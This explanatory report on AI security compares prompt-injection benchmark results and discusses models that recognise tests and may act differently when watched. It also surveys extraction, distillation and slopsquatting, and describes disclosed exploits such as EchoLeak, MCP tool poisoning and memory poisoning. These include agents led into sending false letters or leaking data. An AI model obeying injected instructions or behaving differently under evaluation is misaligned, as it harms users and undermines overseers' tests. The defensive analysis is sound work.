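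The results for indirect attacks are less impressive. On several of OpenAI's own tests involving web browsing and developer tools, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted more than 97% of attacks, so up to 3% may have succeeded. That upper limit is close to the 3.1% in Anthropic's card and about 60 times the 0.05% for direct attacks.

Part of this difference probably comes from where the attacks originated. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, though it measured the 0.05% in environments it had held back from training. The 0.05% is also an average over every attack GPT-Red tried, whereas Gray Swan had kept only attacks that worked well on several models. OpenAI's account of GPT-Red doesn't define "direct", and its earlier definition of prompt injection excluded attacks by the user. The two percentages therefore can't show how much harder it is for a model to resist an attack in an email than one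 from the user.

GPT-5.6 Sol did only slightly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on Gray Swan's benchmark. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had also trained against an early version of GPT-Red, so the comparison does not measure the method's whole effect. Still, if training against the full-strength version had given GPT-5.6 a general ability to ignore injected text, one would expect a drop of more than 0.8 points. The model may have learned mostly to resist the kinds of attack that GPT-Red tends to write.

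### What repeated attempts add

Developers increasingly report the chance of at least one success in several attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, with *p* = 3.1% and *n* = 15, the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, gives

1 − 0.969¹⁵ ≈ 37.6%.

The reported figure is 20.0%. An older result shows the gap much more clearly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks from another Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The formula predicts near-certain success within 100.

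| Model | One attempt | Attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, September | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |

Rounding can't explain the July result for Opus 5. Even if the true single-attempt rate were 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, the formula would give 2.2%.

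The formula fails because some targets are much easier to attack than others. In the computer-use test, Shade's attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.54% of the time, or about 15 times in 2,800 attempts, and every success came in the same scenario. About 7.5% of the 200 attempts in that scenario worked, and none did in the other 13 scenarios. Fifteen attempts at the weak scenario would have about a 69% chance of at least one success. Averaged over all 14 scenarios, the chance is 4.9%, but the formula gives 7.8% when applied to the overall rate.

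The same thing happens whenever the chances are unequal. After a few attempts, an attack on a very weak scenario has almost certainly succeeded, so further attempts add little, while a strong scenario continues to resist. The true average is therefore always lower than the formula gives for the average chance. GPT-5.6 Sol's figures would fit if 22% of scenarios had a 14% chance of success per attempt and the rest had none. The average success rate would then be 3.1% for one attempt and about 20% for 15. The real pattern is surely less tidy, but it must be uneven in a similar way.

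The reported 20.0% is less alarming than 37.6%, but a company whose use of the agent resembles one of the weak scenarios faces a risk far above either number. The calculation also assumes that attackers learn nothing from failure. Gray Swan's benchmark replays attacks from a fixed list, while a person who studied each refusal might improve with every attempt. But Anthropic points out that repeated attempts in the real world increase the chance of detection.

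GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. Even at that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts, each equally likely to succeed, would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

### How much models improved in a year

Results from tests in which models operate a computer through its screen suggest rapid progress. In February 2026, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking and no safeguards, the technology news site VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's figures. After 200 attempts, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, corresponding to 11 and eight of 14 scenarios. In the July test, which also had 14 scenarios, 200 attempts broke seven for Opus 4.8 and one for Opus 5. Both models had thinking and no safeguards.

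VentureBeat reported that all 200 attack attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. Shade later succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 coding scenarios, even with thinking on. The newer model may have been worse at resisting attacks, but a harder test is the more plausible explanation for the apparent decline.

Shade's training may also explain part of the apparent improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. For the July coding test, Gray Swan had trained Shade against "a previous set of models", which the card does not name. If Opus 4.8 was among them, Shade had been trained against that model but not against Opus 5, and some of the fall from 7.03% to 0.56% would reflect that difference. The browser results don't have this particular problem and improved by a similar proportion, so the difference in training is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

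Older benchmarks eventually stop being useful because the best models pass almost everything. Anthropic retired the Agent Red Teaming benchmark for this reason in 2026, and OpenAI reports the same of several tests. Replacing them keeps the scores informative but makes it hard to compare results directly from one year to the next.

### Comparing one developer with another

Opus 5's score on Gray Swan's benchmark rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, although the model had not changed. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks, and Anthropic had begun to include fallbacks. A reader who compares Opus 5's July score with another model's September score could easily rank the two models in the wrong order.

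The choice of attacks can also favour some companies. Attackers in a competition tailor their work to the models they are attacking, so those models tend to do worse when Gray Swan replays the attacks. Anthropic warned in July that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was not directly comparable with the others because it had been a target. In September, Anthropic dropped from its comparison every model that had been a target in the recent competitions. This is fairer, but it leaves fewer models to compare, and the remaining models may still share weaknesses with those that were targets.

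The safeguards also differed. In July, Gray Swan's attacks targeted Claude models without extra protections and other companies' models through their public endpoints (the addresses where customers send requests), which may have had their own filters. Any such filters would make the other companies look better, so this difference can't explain Anthropic's lead and may understate it. But the comparison is a poor guide to the models themselves, because nobody outside those companies knows which protections were running.

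Gray Swan's involvement makes the benchmark more credible than a test written by Anthropic alone, but it isn't fully independent of the companies. Dziemian's co-authors included employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and staff from the British and American government institutes. Developers have good reasons to take part, since they know their systems and can fix what the competition finds. But they also learn what kind of attack the benchmark contains, and can train for it even without seeing the exact attacks. Anthropic states that it did not train Opus 5 on the environments used in its browser test.

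Live attacks by people would be a useful check. Anthropic's earlier cards included results from a bug bounty, in which participants attacked the company's latest model directly. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it was still setting up the bounty for that model, so customers had to decide whether to adopt it before those results were available.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it has recognised a test. Anthropic looks for this in its behavioural audits, where software puts a model through many invented situations and investigators examine the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects the results. The model seemed to treat the situation as a test, and to let that belief affect a real choice, in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and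 43% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.2 on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

A model's written output does not reliably show what it has recognised. Opus 5 wrote less often than Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5 that it suspected it was being tested, but Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity still found cases where it was aware of a grader without mentioning it.

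cheema objects that Anthropic reports how often this happens in Mythos 5.2 but gives little or no estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The objection concerns audits of the model's general conduct, and the percentages may be quite different in tests of prompt injection. It applies there too, though. An agent that suspects a test might look harder for hidden instructions, which would make the published success rates too low. It might equally decide that nothing in front of it is real and follow an instruction it would otherwise reject. The arena gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously, because one of its most widely effective groups of attacks told the model that it was in a simulation.

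OpenAI's vending-machine trial largely avoids the problem because the final attack reached an agent that was doing its normal job. Such trials are harder to repeat hundreds of times, and in most businesses a successful attack would do more damage than cancelling a snack order.

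## What outputs reveal and what attackers can predict

An attacker can benefit from collecting a model's answers or predicting its mistakes, even if the model resists every injection. Researchers study these attacks by sending a model many queries and counting its responses.

### Recovering training data

Training adjusts a model's weights to make each next token of the training text more probable. If a passage appears many times, the model may come to assign its tokens such high probabilities that it can reproduce the passage word for word. Researchers call this memorisation. Training-data extraction means recovering such passages from the model's answers.

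Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues extracted training data from OpenAI's GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They picked 1,800 samples that looked memorised from a large amount of generated text and confirmed that 604 came from the training data. Some contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some of the memorised text appeared in only one training document.

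In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT for about $200. Chatbots had seemed safer because developers train them to answer questions instead of continuing a text, but an unusual request made ChatGPT drop that behaviour. OpenAI had not published the training data, so the researchers counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens with text from the web. The longest match was just over 4,000 characters.

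Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover whole books. In August and September 2025 they tested four commercial models on 13 books through ordinary paid access. They supplied a short opening passage from each book and no other text from it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied without a jailbreak, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 needed one. The score for each run was

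share recovered = *m* / *B*,

where *B* is the number of words in the book and *m* is the number the model reproduced, in the right order, in nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The costs leave out the initial jailbreaks.

| Model | Share recovered | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
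| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The table can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but the rest of the book may still be in its weights. Harry Potter was also unusually easy to extract. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of four books, two of them still in copyright, but most runs on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. As a check, Ahmed and colleagues tested the models on a novel published after their training data ended, and none could continue it.

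Extracting a novel this way cost about $120, so few people would do it just to read the book. The results matter more in court, since Ahmed and colleagues note that the judges in two American copyright cases had seen no compelling evidence of such copying. The results are weaker evidence about private records, because a famous book probably appears many times in a training set, while a customer's email may appear only once. The GPT-2 study showed that text can be extracted even if it appears in a single training document, but we can't infer from the Harry Potter result how often that happens.

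### Inferring that a record was in the training set

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of patients with a certain illness, for example, learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. Models tend to give slightly higher probabilities to text they were trained on, which gives the attacker a clue.

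A high probability proves little by itself, because some text is easy to predict anyway. The strongest attacks therefore use reference models, which the attacker trains on similar data, some with the record and some without it. The attacker then compares how well each group explains the target model's score:

Λ = Pr(score | record included) / Pr(score | record left out).

A large Λ suggests that the target model trained on the record. Training so many reference models takes a lot of compute, so earlier researchers either used weaker attacks, which often did little better than guessing, or tested small models.

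Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained reference models on more than 20 billion tokens of web text to attack models with between 10 million and one billion weights. The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen record from the training set scores higher than a randomly chosen record from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

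An attack with an AUC of 0.7 can be nearly useless for identifying which individual records were in the training set. Suppose the scores of included and excluded records follow bell curves of equal width, and the attacker sets a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of excluded records. The attack then catches about 6% of the included ones. If one candidate record in 100 was in the training set, about 95% of the flagged records would be false alarms.

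The attacker also needs the probabilities behind the model's answers, which many chatbots don't display, and a good idea of what the training data looked like. Today's leading models are far larger than the ones Hayes and colleagues tested, and training many reference copies of one would cost more than almost any attacker could afford. Extraction works only on text the model has memorised well, but it then gives much firmer proof, because a model that recites thousands of words of a book must have trained on them.

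### Disclosing the system prompt

A system prompt is easier to recover than training data because it is in the model's context whenever the model answers. The model can repeat, translate or summarise it. Perez and Ribeiro showed this in 2022 with prompt-leaking experiments on GPT-3.

A model may invent a plausible system prompt instead of disclosing the real one, which can make it hard for attackers to tell whether they have succeeded. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2024), Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tested simple text attacks on 11 models whose prompts they knew. They found that the attacks usually worked, and developed a way to estimate whether a recovered prompt was genuine.

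Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether companies can now keep system prompts secret. In *Just Ask*, coding agents questioned leading models through standard paid access, within the providers' normal rate limits. The paper concludes that "prompt secrecy is not achievable with current technology". *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* reports that existing attacks work less well when system prompts are longer and more structured, for example when they include tool definitions, and when the attacker can see only part of the output.

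The results are compatible because the second paper measures attacks that researchers designed for short, simple prompts, and a better attack may recover what those miss. Its test prompts came from public collections of leaked prompts, which suggests that many real products have failed to keep their prompts secret. Long prompts and hidden outputs may make prompts harder to extract, but a company would be unwise to rely on them.

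The harm from disclosing a prompt depends on what the company wrote in it. An instruction to use a friendly tone is of little use to anyone. A list of the requests an assistant must refuse may help someone plan another attack, and a password gives anyone who reads it access to whatever it protects. Companies can avoid the worst outcome by keeping passwords out of the context.

### Copying a model through its answers

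Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used model extraction to recover some internal details of commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). A model's last step turns a short internal list of numbers, *x*, into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

*z* = *W x*.

Here *z* is the list of scores and *W* is a table of weights. If *x* has 1,024 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, every list of 50,000 scores is a mixture of the same 1,024 patterns. The scores therefore carry information about *W*. For under $20, the researchers recovered this entire last layer, up to a mathematical ambiguity, from each of two older OpenAI models, but not the rest of the weights. The attack required a service that let customers see or adjust token scores, and OpenAI and Google later restricted those features.

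An attacker can copy a model's abilities using only its answers. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Distillation counts as an attack here when someone does it to another company's model against that company's wishes. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls this adversarial distillation and defines it as the "systematic and unauthorized use" of a model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another.

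An answer is more useful to the student model if it comes with the reasoning that led to it. OpenAI withholds its models' full reasoning and describes its efforts to protect that reasoning in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026). *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises the results. In OpenAI's tests on coding and defensive security, students trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries. Attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

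A rate of 0.2% would give little protection if the attacker wanted a single password, since a few hundred attempts might be enough. A distiller needs thousands of examples, and at the lower rate each one takes 270 times as many attempts. O’Shei objects to the secrecy itself, because customers use the reasoning to notice when an agent is going wrong. The same reasoning can also help a competitor copy the model.

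### What developers alleged in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and said the companies had used resellers to get around this.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Stated basis for the accusation |
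|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | Request data traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, use of tools | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours, which would be odd for thousands of unrelated customers.

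The same month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in a memo to Congress, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. In September OpenAI disclosed a campaign aimed at its models' protected reasoning. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI shut the campaign down. The operators had used a bug, since fixed, to get the model to reproduce its protected reasoning in readable form without breaking OpenAI's encryption.

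OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people working for Moonshot, though it was unsure whether all the activity was connected. Its statement included no technical evidence for the attribution, and the company told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information for security reasons.

The US government made the broadest accusation. In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had accused. The agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

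Some of the advisory's details can't be right as printed. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. DeepSeek released later versions of V3, so the agencies may have merged several episodes. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, so a company could collect its outputs without an OpenAI account. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to treat the lists as precise.

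### How the accused replied

None of the three companies had answered Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In July, a White House adviser accused Moonshot of copying American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to make its Kimi K3. Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes the Moonshot employee Randy Xian's sarcastic reply that the company must therefore have trained a leading model "in JUST 15 DAYS".

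Xian's point makes it less likely that Moonshot built K3 from Fable 5's answers from the beginning. The answers could still have played a smaller role, because a developer can fine-tune a nearly finished model on new examples in a few days. Xian's point also doesn't cover the millions of earlier exchanges that Anthropic reported in February.

Other critics rejected the accusations for different reasons. Several AI experts whom Shen cites said that training on a model's outputs isn't theft of intellectual property, since nobody holds copyright in those outputs. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article for the state-run *Global Times*, that China's Ministry of Commerce called the American advisory groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique. The ministry had also said in July that many American companies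 distil Chinese models.

These arguments mostly concern whether distillation is wrong, not whether the campaigns took place. Anthropic's account of the campaigns is the most detailed, and the traffic it describes moving to a new model within a day is hard to explain as ordinary customer use. But outsiders can't check the accusers' logs. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these companies and cites the campaigns as a reason to restrict their access to chips.

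Even complete logs wouldn't show how much Claude's answers improved Kimi, though they could prove that Moonshot collected them. Measuring the improvement would require training a version of Kimi without those answers, which only Moonshot could do.

### Telling copying from ordinary use

Anthropic gives an example of a distiller's prompt that asks for careful data analysis with complete reasoning. The prompt became suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

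Counting each account's requests doesn't help much. Anthropic's totals average about 690 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, and OpenAI's figures for 24 and 25 July average four prompts per user. Developers therefore look for links between accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and repeated wording. Resellers make those links harder to see. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

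Some legitimate work also looks like copying. Churilov (2026) sent almost 40,000 programming questions to each of five models for *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, a study of a different problem. The traffic to each model was more than a quarter of what Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, and it was repetitive and concentrated on one valuable skill. A detector based only on volume and subject might flag an independent researcher.

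NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which would make the copied data less useful. A customer mistaken for a distiller could be harmed by the altered answers without ever knowing they had been changed.

A distiller can also avoid dealing with the developer by buying conversations that other people have had with the model. The developer then sees only ordinary use by real customers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this method harder to stop than direct copying.

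### Invented package names

Attackers can also exploit a model's errors if they can predict them. Programmers build software from packages, bundles of ready-made code that they download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model that writes code sometimes names a package that doesn't exist. Anyone can then register that name and upload malicious code under it. If the model gives the same name to another programmer, and that programmer installs the package, the attacker's code runs on the programmer's computer. The attacker doesn't have to contact the victim or influence the model.

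This is called slopsquatting, a blend of "slop", meaning poor AI output, and "typosquatting", the older trick of registering misspelt names. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the term and the developer Andrew Nesbitt with popularising it.

Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security tested the idea in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (2024) by uploading an empty package to PyPI under a name that models had repeatedly invented. The package received more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and a research project at Alibaba included it in its installation instructions.

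The test showed that an invented name can attract real installations, but it can't show how many came from AI advice. The name closely resembled the name of a real tool from the AI company Hugging Face, so people could have guessed it themselves. Anyone who followed Alibaba's instructions would have installed the package without consulting a model.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured the problem on a larger scale in *We Have a Package for You!* (2025). They generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models, which included 205,474 different invented package names. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The researchers also took a sample of prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. About 43% of the invented names came back every time, while 39% never did. An attacker would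 want the names that recur, and can find them by asking the same questions.

### Newer rates

Churilov gave the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries in November. The table shows two ways of counting the invented names, and how often each model refused or returned no usable code.

| Model | Share of package mentions | Share of answers | No usable code |
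|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the worst rate per mention and the best rate per answer, largely because it often wrote no code. Churilov ran it with minimal reasoning to save money, so it might do better in normal use.

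DeepSeek's model, the only open one, is now level with the commercial models, which may not have improved since 2024. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10%, about a quarter higher than the latest version, partly because they counted some correct code as invented. This happened because the name a programmer writes in Python code can differ from the package's name in the registry. If the 2024 study made the same mistake, its rates are also somewhat too high, and a fair comparison would show little or no progress.

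All five models invented the same 104 package names. These make up under 5% of the 2,282 different names in the study but 42% of all mentions of invented packages, so an attacker could concentrate on a short list and reach customers of several companies. Each shared name is still rare, appearing on average 26 times in almost 200,000 answers. The registries also reserve or prohibit some of these names, so attackers can't register them.

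About six months after the models invented the 2,282 names, people had registered only 25 of them, or 1.1%. One of those packages carried malware, which npm removed. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers also register such names to stop attackers from using them. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages before the study began.

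Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for most of that period, which made it possible to test whether publication attracts attackers. In the main comparison, nobody registered any of 87 published names, while someone registered two of 101 similar unpublished ones. This is mild reassurance at best, because the archive holding the list had only 20 downloads and the test was too small to detect an increase in registrations of less than about tenfold.

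Programmers can check that a package exists before installing it, but this doesn't protect them once an attacker has registered the name. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) used 300 prompts to test models that run on a programmer's own computer. Half of the names their detector flagged already existed on PyPI, as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. An existence check would have passed all of these, so Raj and Sahu also trained a classifier to judge each package by its name and registry record. An agent could run such checks automatically, but it could also install a package before anyone had read its name.

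## Flaws found in products and attacks seen in use

Evidence about attacks on working AI products comes from researchers' demonstrations, public challenges, and attacks by criminals or states. A demonstration on the real software, usually against the researchers' own test accounts, proves that an attack can work. A public challenge lets many strangers attack a live system with its owner's consent, which gives some idea of how hard the attack is. Only an attack on an unwilling victim shows that somebody thought it worth using. "Real-world attack" can mean any of these, so it helps to ask whose data or money the attacker took.

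### Five disclosed flaws

Each flaw in the table let an outsider misuse access that a user had given to an AI product.

| Product | Entry point | Authority misused | Harm shown | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | An email | Reading the user's mail and files | Private data left the company | Microsoft changed its servers |
| Agents with third-party tools | A tool's description | Using the user's other tools | Theft of messages | No single fix covers every product |
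| ChatGPT Atlas | An email | Acting in the user's accounts | A false letter of resignation | OpenAI retrained the model and strengthened its safeguards |
| Claude for Chrome | Another browser extension | Reading mail, documents and calendar | An outsider could start tasks that read them | Incomplete on 14 July 2026 |
| OpenClaw and similar assistants | An email | Writing to the assistant's memory | A false memory changed later behaviour | The defences tested did not reliably stop it |

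#### EchoLeak

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outsider's email could make Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office software, leak company data. When the user later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with internal documents. It then put private information into its answer in a form that sent the information outside the company as soon as the answer appeared on screen. The attack got past an injection detector, a link filter and a restriction on which sites the display could contact.

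The security company Aim Security reported the flaw privately in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May, before the public announcement in June, and customers didn't have to install anything. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone using a prompt injection to take data from a production system. But it was a demonstration, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. It may not have been the first, since *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier demonstrations that took data from Bing Chat in 2023 and Slack's assistant in 2024.

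Microsoft, whose product contained the flaw, rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). These scores don't measure how often anyone exploits the flaw.

#### Tool descriptions

On 1 April 2025, *MCP Security Notification*, by the security company Invariant Labs, warned that a dishonest supplier could hide instructions in the description of a tool connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The company named Anthropic, OpenAI, the automation service Zapier and the coding tool Cursor among the providers affected.

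*Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) recounts a demonstration by Invariant in which a tool that appeared to supply random facts led an agent to send the user's WhatsApp message history to an attacker. The agent used a WhatsApp connection that the user had already approved, so asking for approval of each new tool would not have helped much. Models need to read tool descriptions to use the tools, so a company can't simply remove the descriptions.

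Ten days after its warning, Invariant launched a scanner for this kind of flaw, described in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), so it had a commercial reason to call the problem critical. However, it had also published code that lets others check that the attack works.

#### ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI found a flaw in its browser, Atlas, whose agent can click and type in the user's accounts. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an email written by an automated attacker. The user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across the email while doing this and instead sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

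The automated attacker could test each idea on a simulated agent and read that agent's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders, so a criminal would have had a harder job. In response, OpenAI trained a new version of the model against such attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it, but it expects that nobody will ever fully solve the problem.

#### Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Claude act on web pages. In July 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported Manifold Security's finding that another extension could start any of nine tasks built into Claude for Chrome. Three of these tasks read the user's email, latest Google document or calendar. The other extension must already be able to run code on Claude's website, although Constantin (2026) writes in *AI agent security* that "any browser extension you install" can start the tasks. By default,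 the user must also approve the task, but it runs silently if the user has switched approvals off.

The flaw is closer to Hardy's confused deputy than to indirect prompt injection, which is how Manifold classifies it. Anthropic, not the attacker, wrote the instructions that Claude follows, and the extension treats a signal from another program as if it came from the user. The flaw appeared whichever Claude model was running, so training the model wouldn't remove it, but a small change to the extension's code could.

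Anthropic had already limited outside programs to the nine tasks in May, after another security company showed that such programs could send Claude their own instructions. Manifold reported the remaining gap on 21 May, and Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem. The Hacker News examined the version released on 7 July and found the gap still open. By contrast, Koi's *ShadowPrompt* reports that Anthropic fixed an earlier flaw in the same extension within 20 days.

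#### Agent memory

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested assistants that keep notes between conversations. An attack succeeded only if one email made the assistant save a false fact or preference, the assistant's visible reply did not reveal this, and the false memory affected its behaviour in a later session.

In 56 test cases, the attack succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 and 71.4% of the time against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code and running Sonnet 4.6. These were laboratory tests, although the emails passed through a real mail server. The researchers trained a model to write the emails by having it practise on their own copy of a similar assistant. None of the seven other attack methods they tried was as reliable, so a less skilled attacker should expect lower rates. But the attacker needs no reply from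 the victim's assistant and can do all the practice where the victim's provider won't see it.

### Harm after the model has answered

A model's output is only text until other software uses it. In EchoLeak, the program displaying Copilot's answer automatically requested something from outside the company, and the request contained private data. If the program had shown the answer as plain text, no data would have left at that point.

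OWASP calls this kind of weakness insecure output handling. An attacker may have influenced the model's output, so the surrounding software should treat it as untrusted, even when the request came from a trusted user.

An attacker can also take over a user's account through the way a program displays a model's answer. If the program pastes the answer into a web page unchanged, the browser may run part of it as code while the user is logged in. Brodt and colleagues list a November 2024 demonstration of this against DeepSeek's web application. Web developers have long prevented the same problem with visitors' comments by converting special characters so that the browser displays them as text. This works just as well for a model's answers and doesn't depend on detecting the injection.

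Software that runs a model's output is harder to protect, because a coding agent has to run commands to do its job. In December 2025 the security company Aikido demonstrated an attack on the project behind Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI. SmarterArticles recounts that a researcher submitted a problem report containing hidden instructions, and the agent ran commands that disclosed the project's access keys. Google fixed the flaw within four days. A list of approved commands gives only partial protection, because many ordinary commands can do damage when someone changes their settings.

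An assistant can also forward an attack to other people. Morris II, a research demonstration from March 2024, was an email whose malicious instructions made an assistant copy them into its outgoing messages. If a recipient's assistant read one of those messages, it could send the instructions on to others. A filter that compares outgoing messages with recent incoming ones might catch the copying, even if the model does not detect the attack.

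Sometimes the later software leaks data without an attacker's involvement. *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), by the security company Check Point's research group, describes a settings file in which Claude Code stores commands that a developer has approved. Some of those commands contain passwords or access keys, and a tool for publishing packages includes the file by default. Check Point found the file in 428 of about 46,500 published packages. About 33 of the 428 exposed working credentials to anyone who downloaded them.

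### How one injection becomes a longer attack

Brodt, Schneier and colleagues argue that prompt injection is often only the first step of an attack that resembles malware. They call prompts designed to carry out such an attack "promptware", and divide the attack into seven stages.

A demonstration against ChatGPT in October 2024 went through five stages of an attack. The attacker's text entered the model's context from a web page (initial access) and overrode the model's normal restrictions (privilege escalation). ChatGPT then saved the instructions in its memory, so they survived the conversation (persistence). The saved instructions told it to keep fetching new instructions from a page the attacker controlled (command and control). It then sent out the user's data (action on the objective).

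The other two stages are reconnaissance and lateral movement. In reconnaissance, the injected text makes the model check which data and tools it can reach, so the attacker doesn't need to know beforehand. In lateral movement, the attack spreads to other agents, applications or users, as Morris II did.

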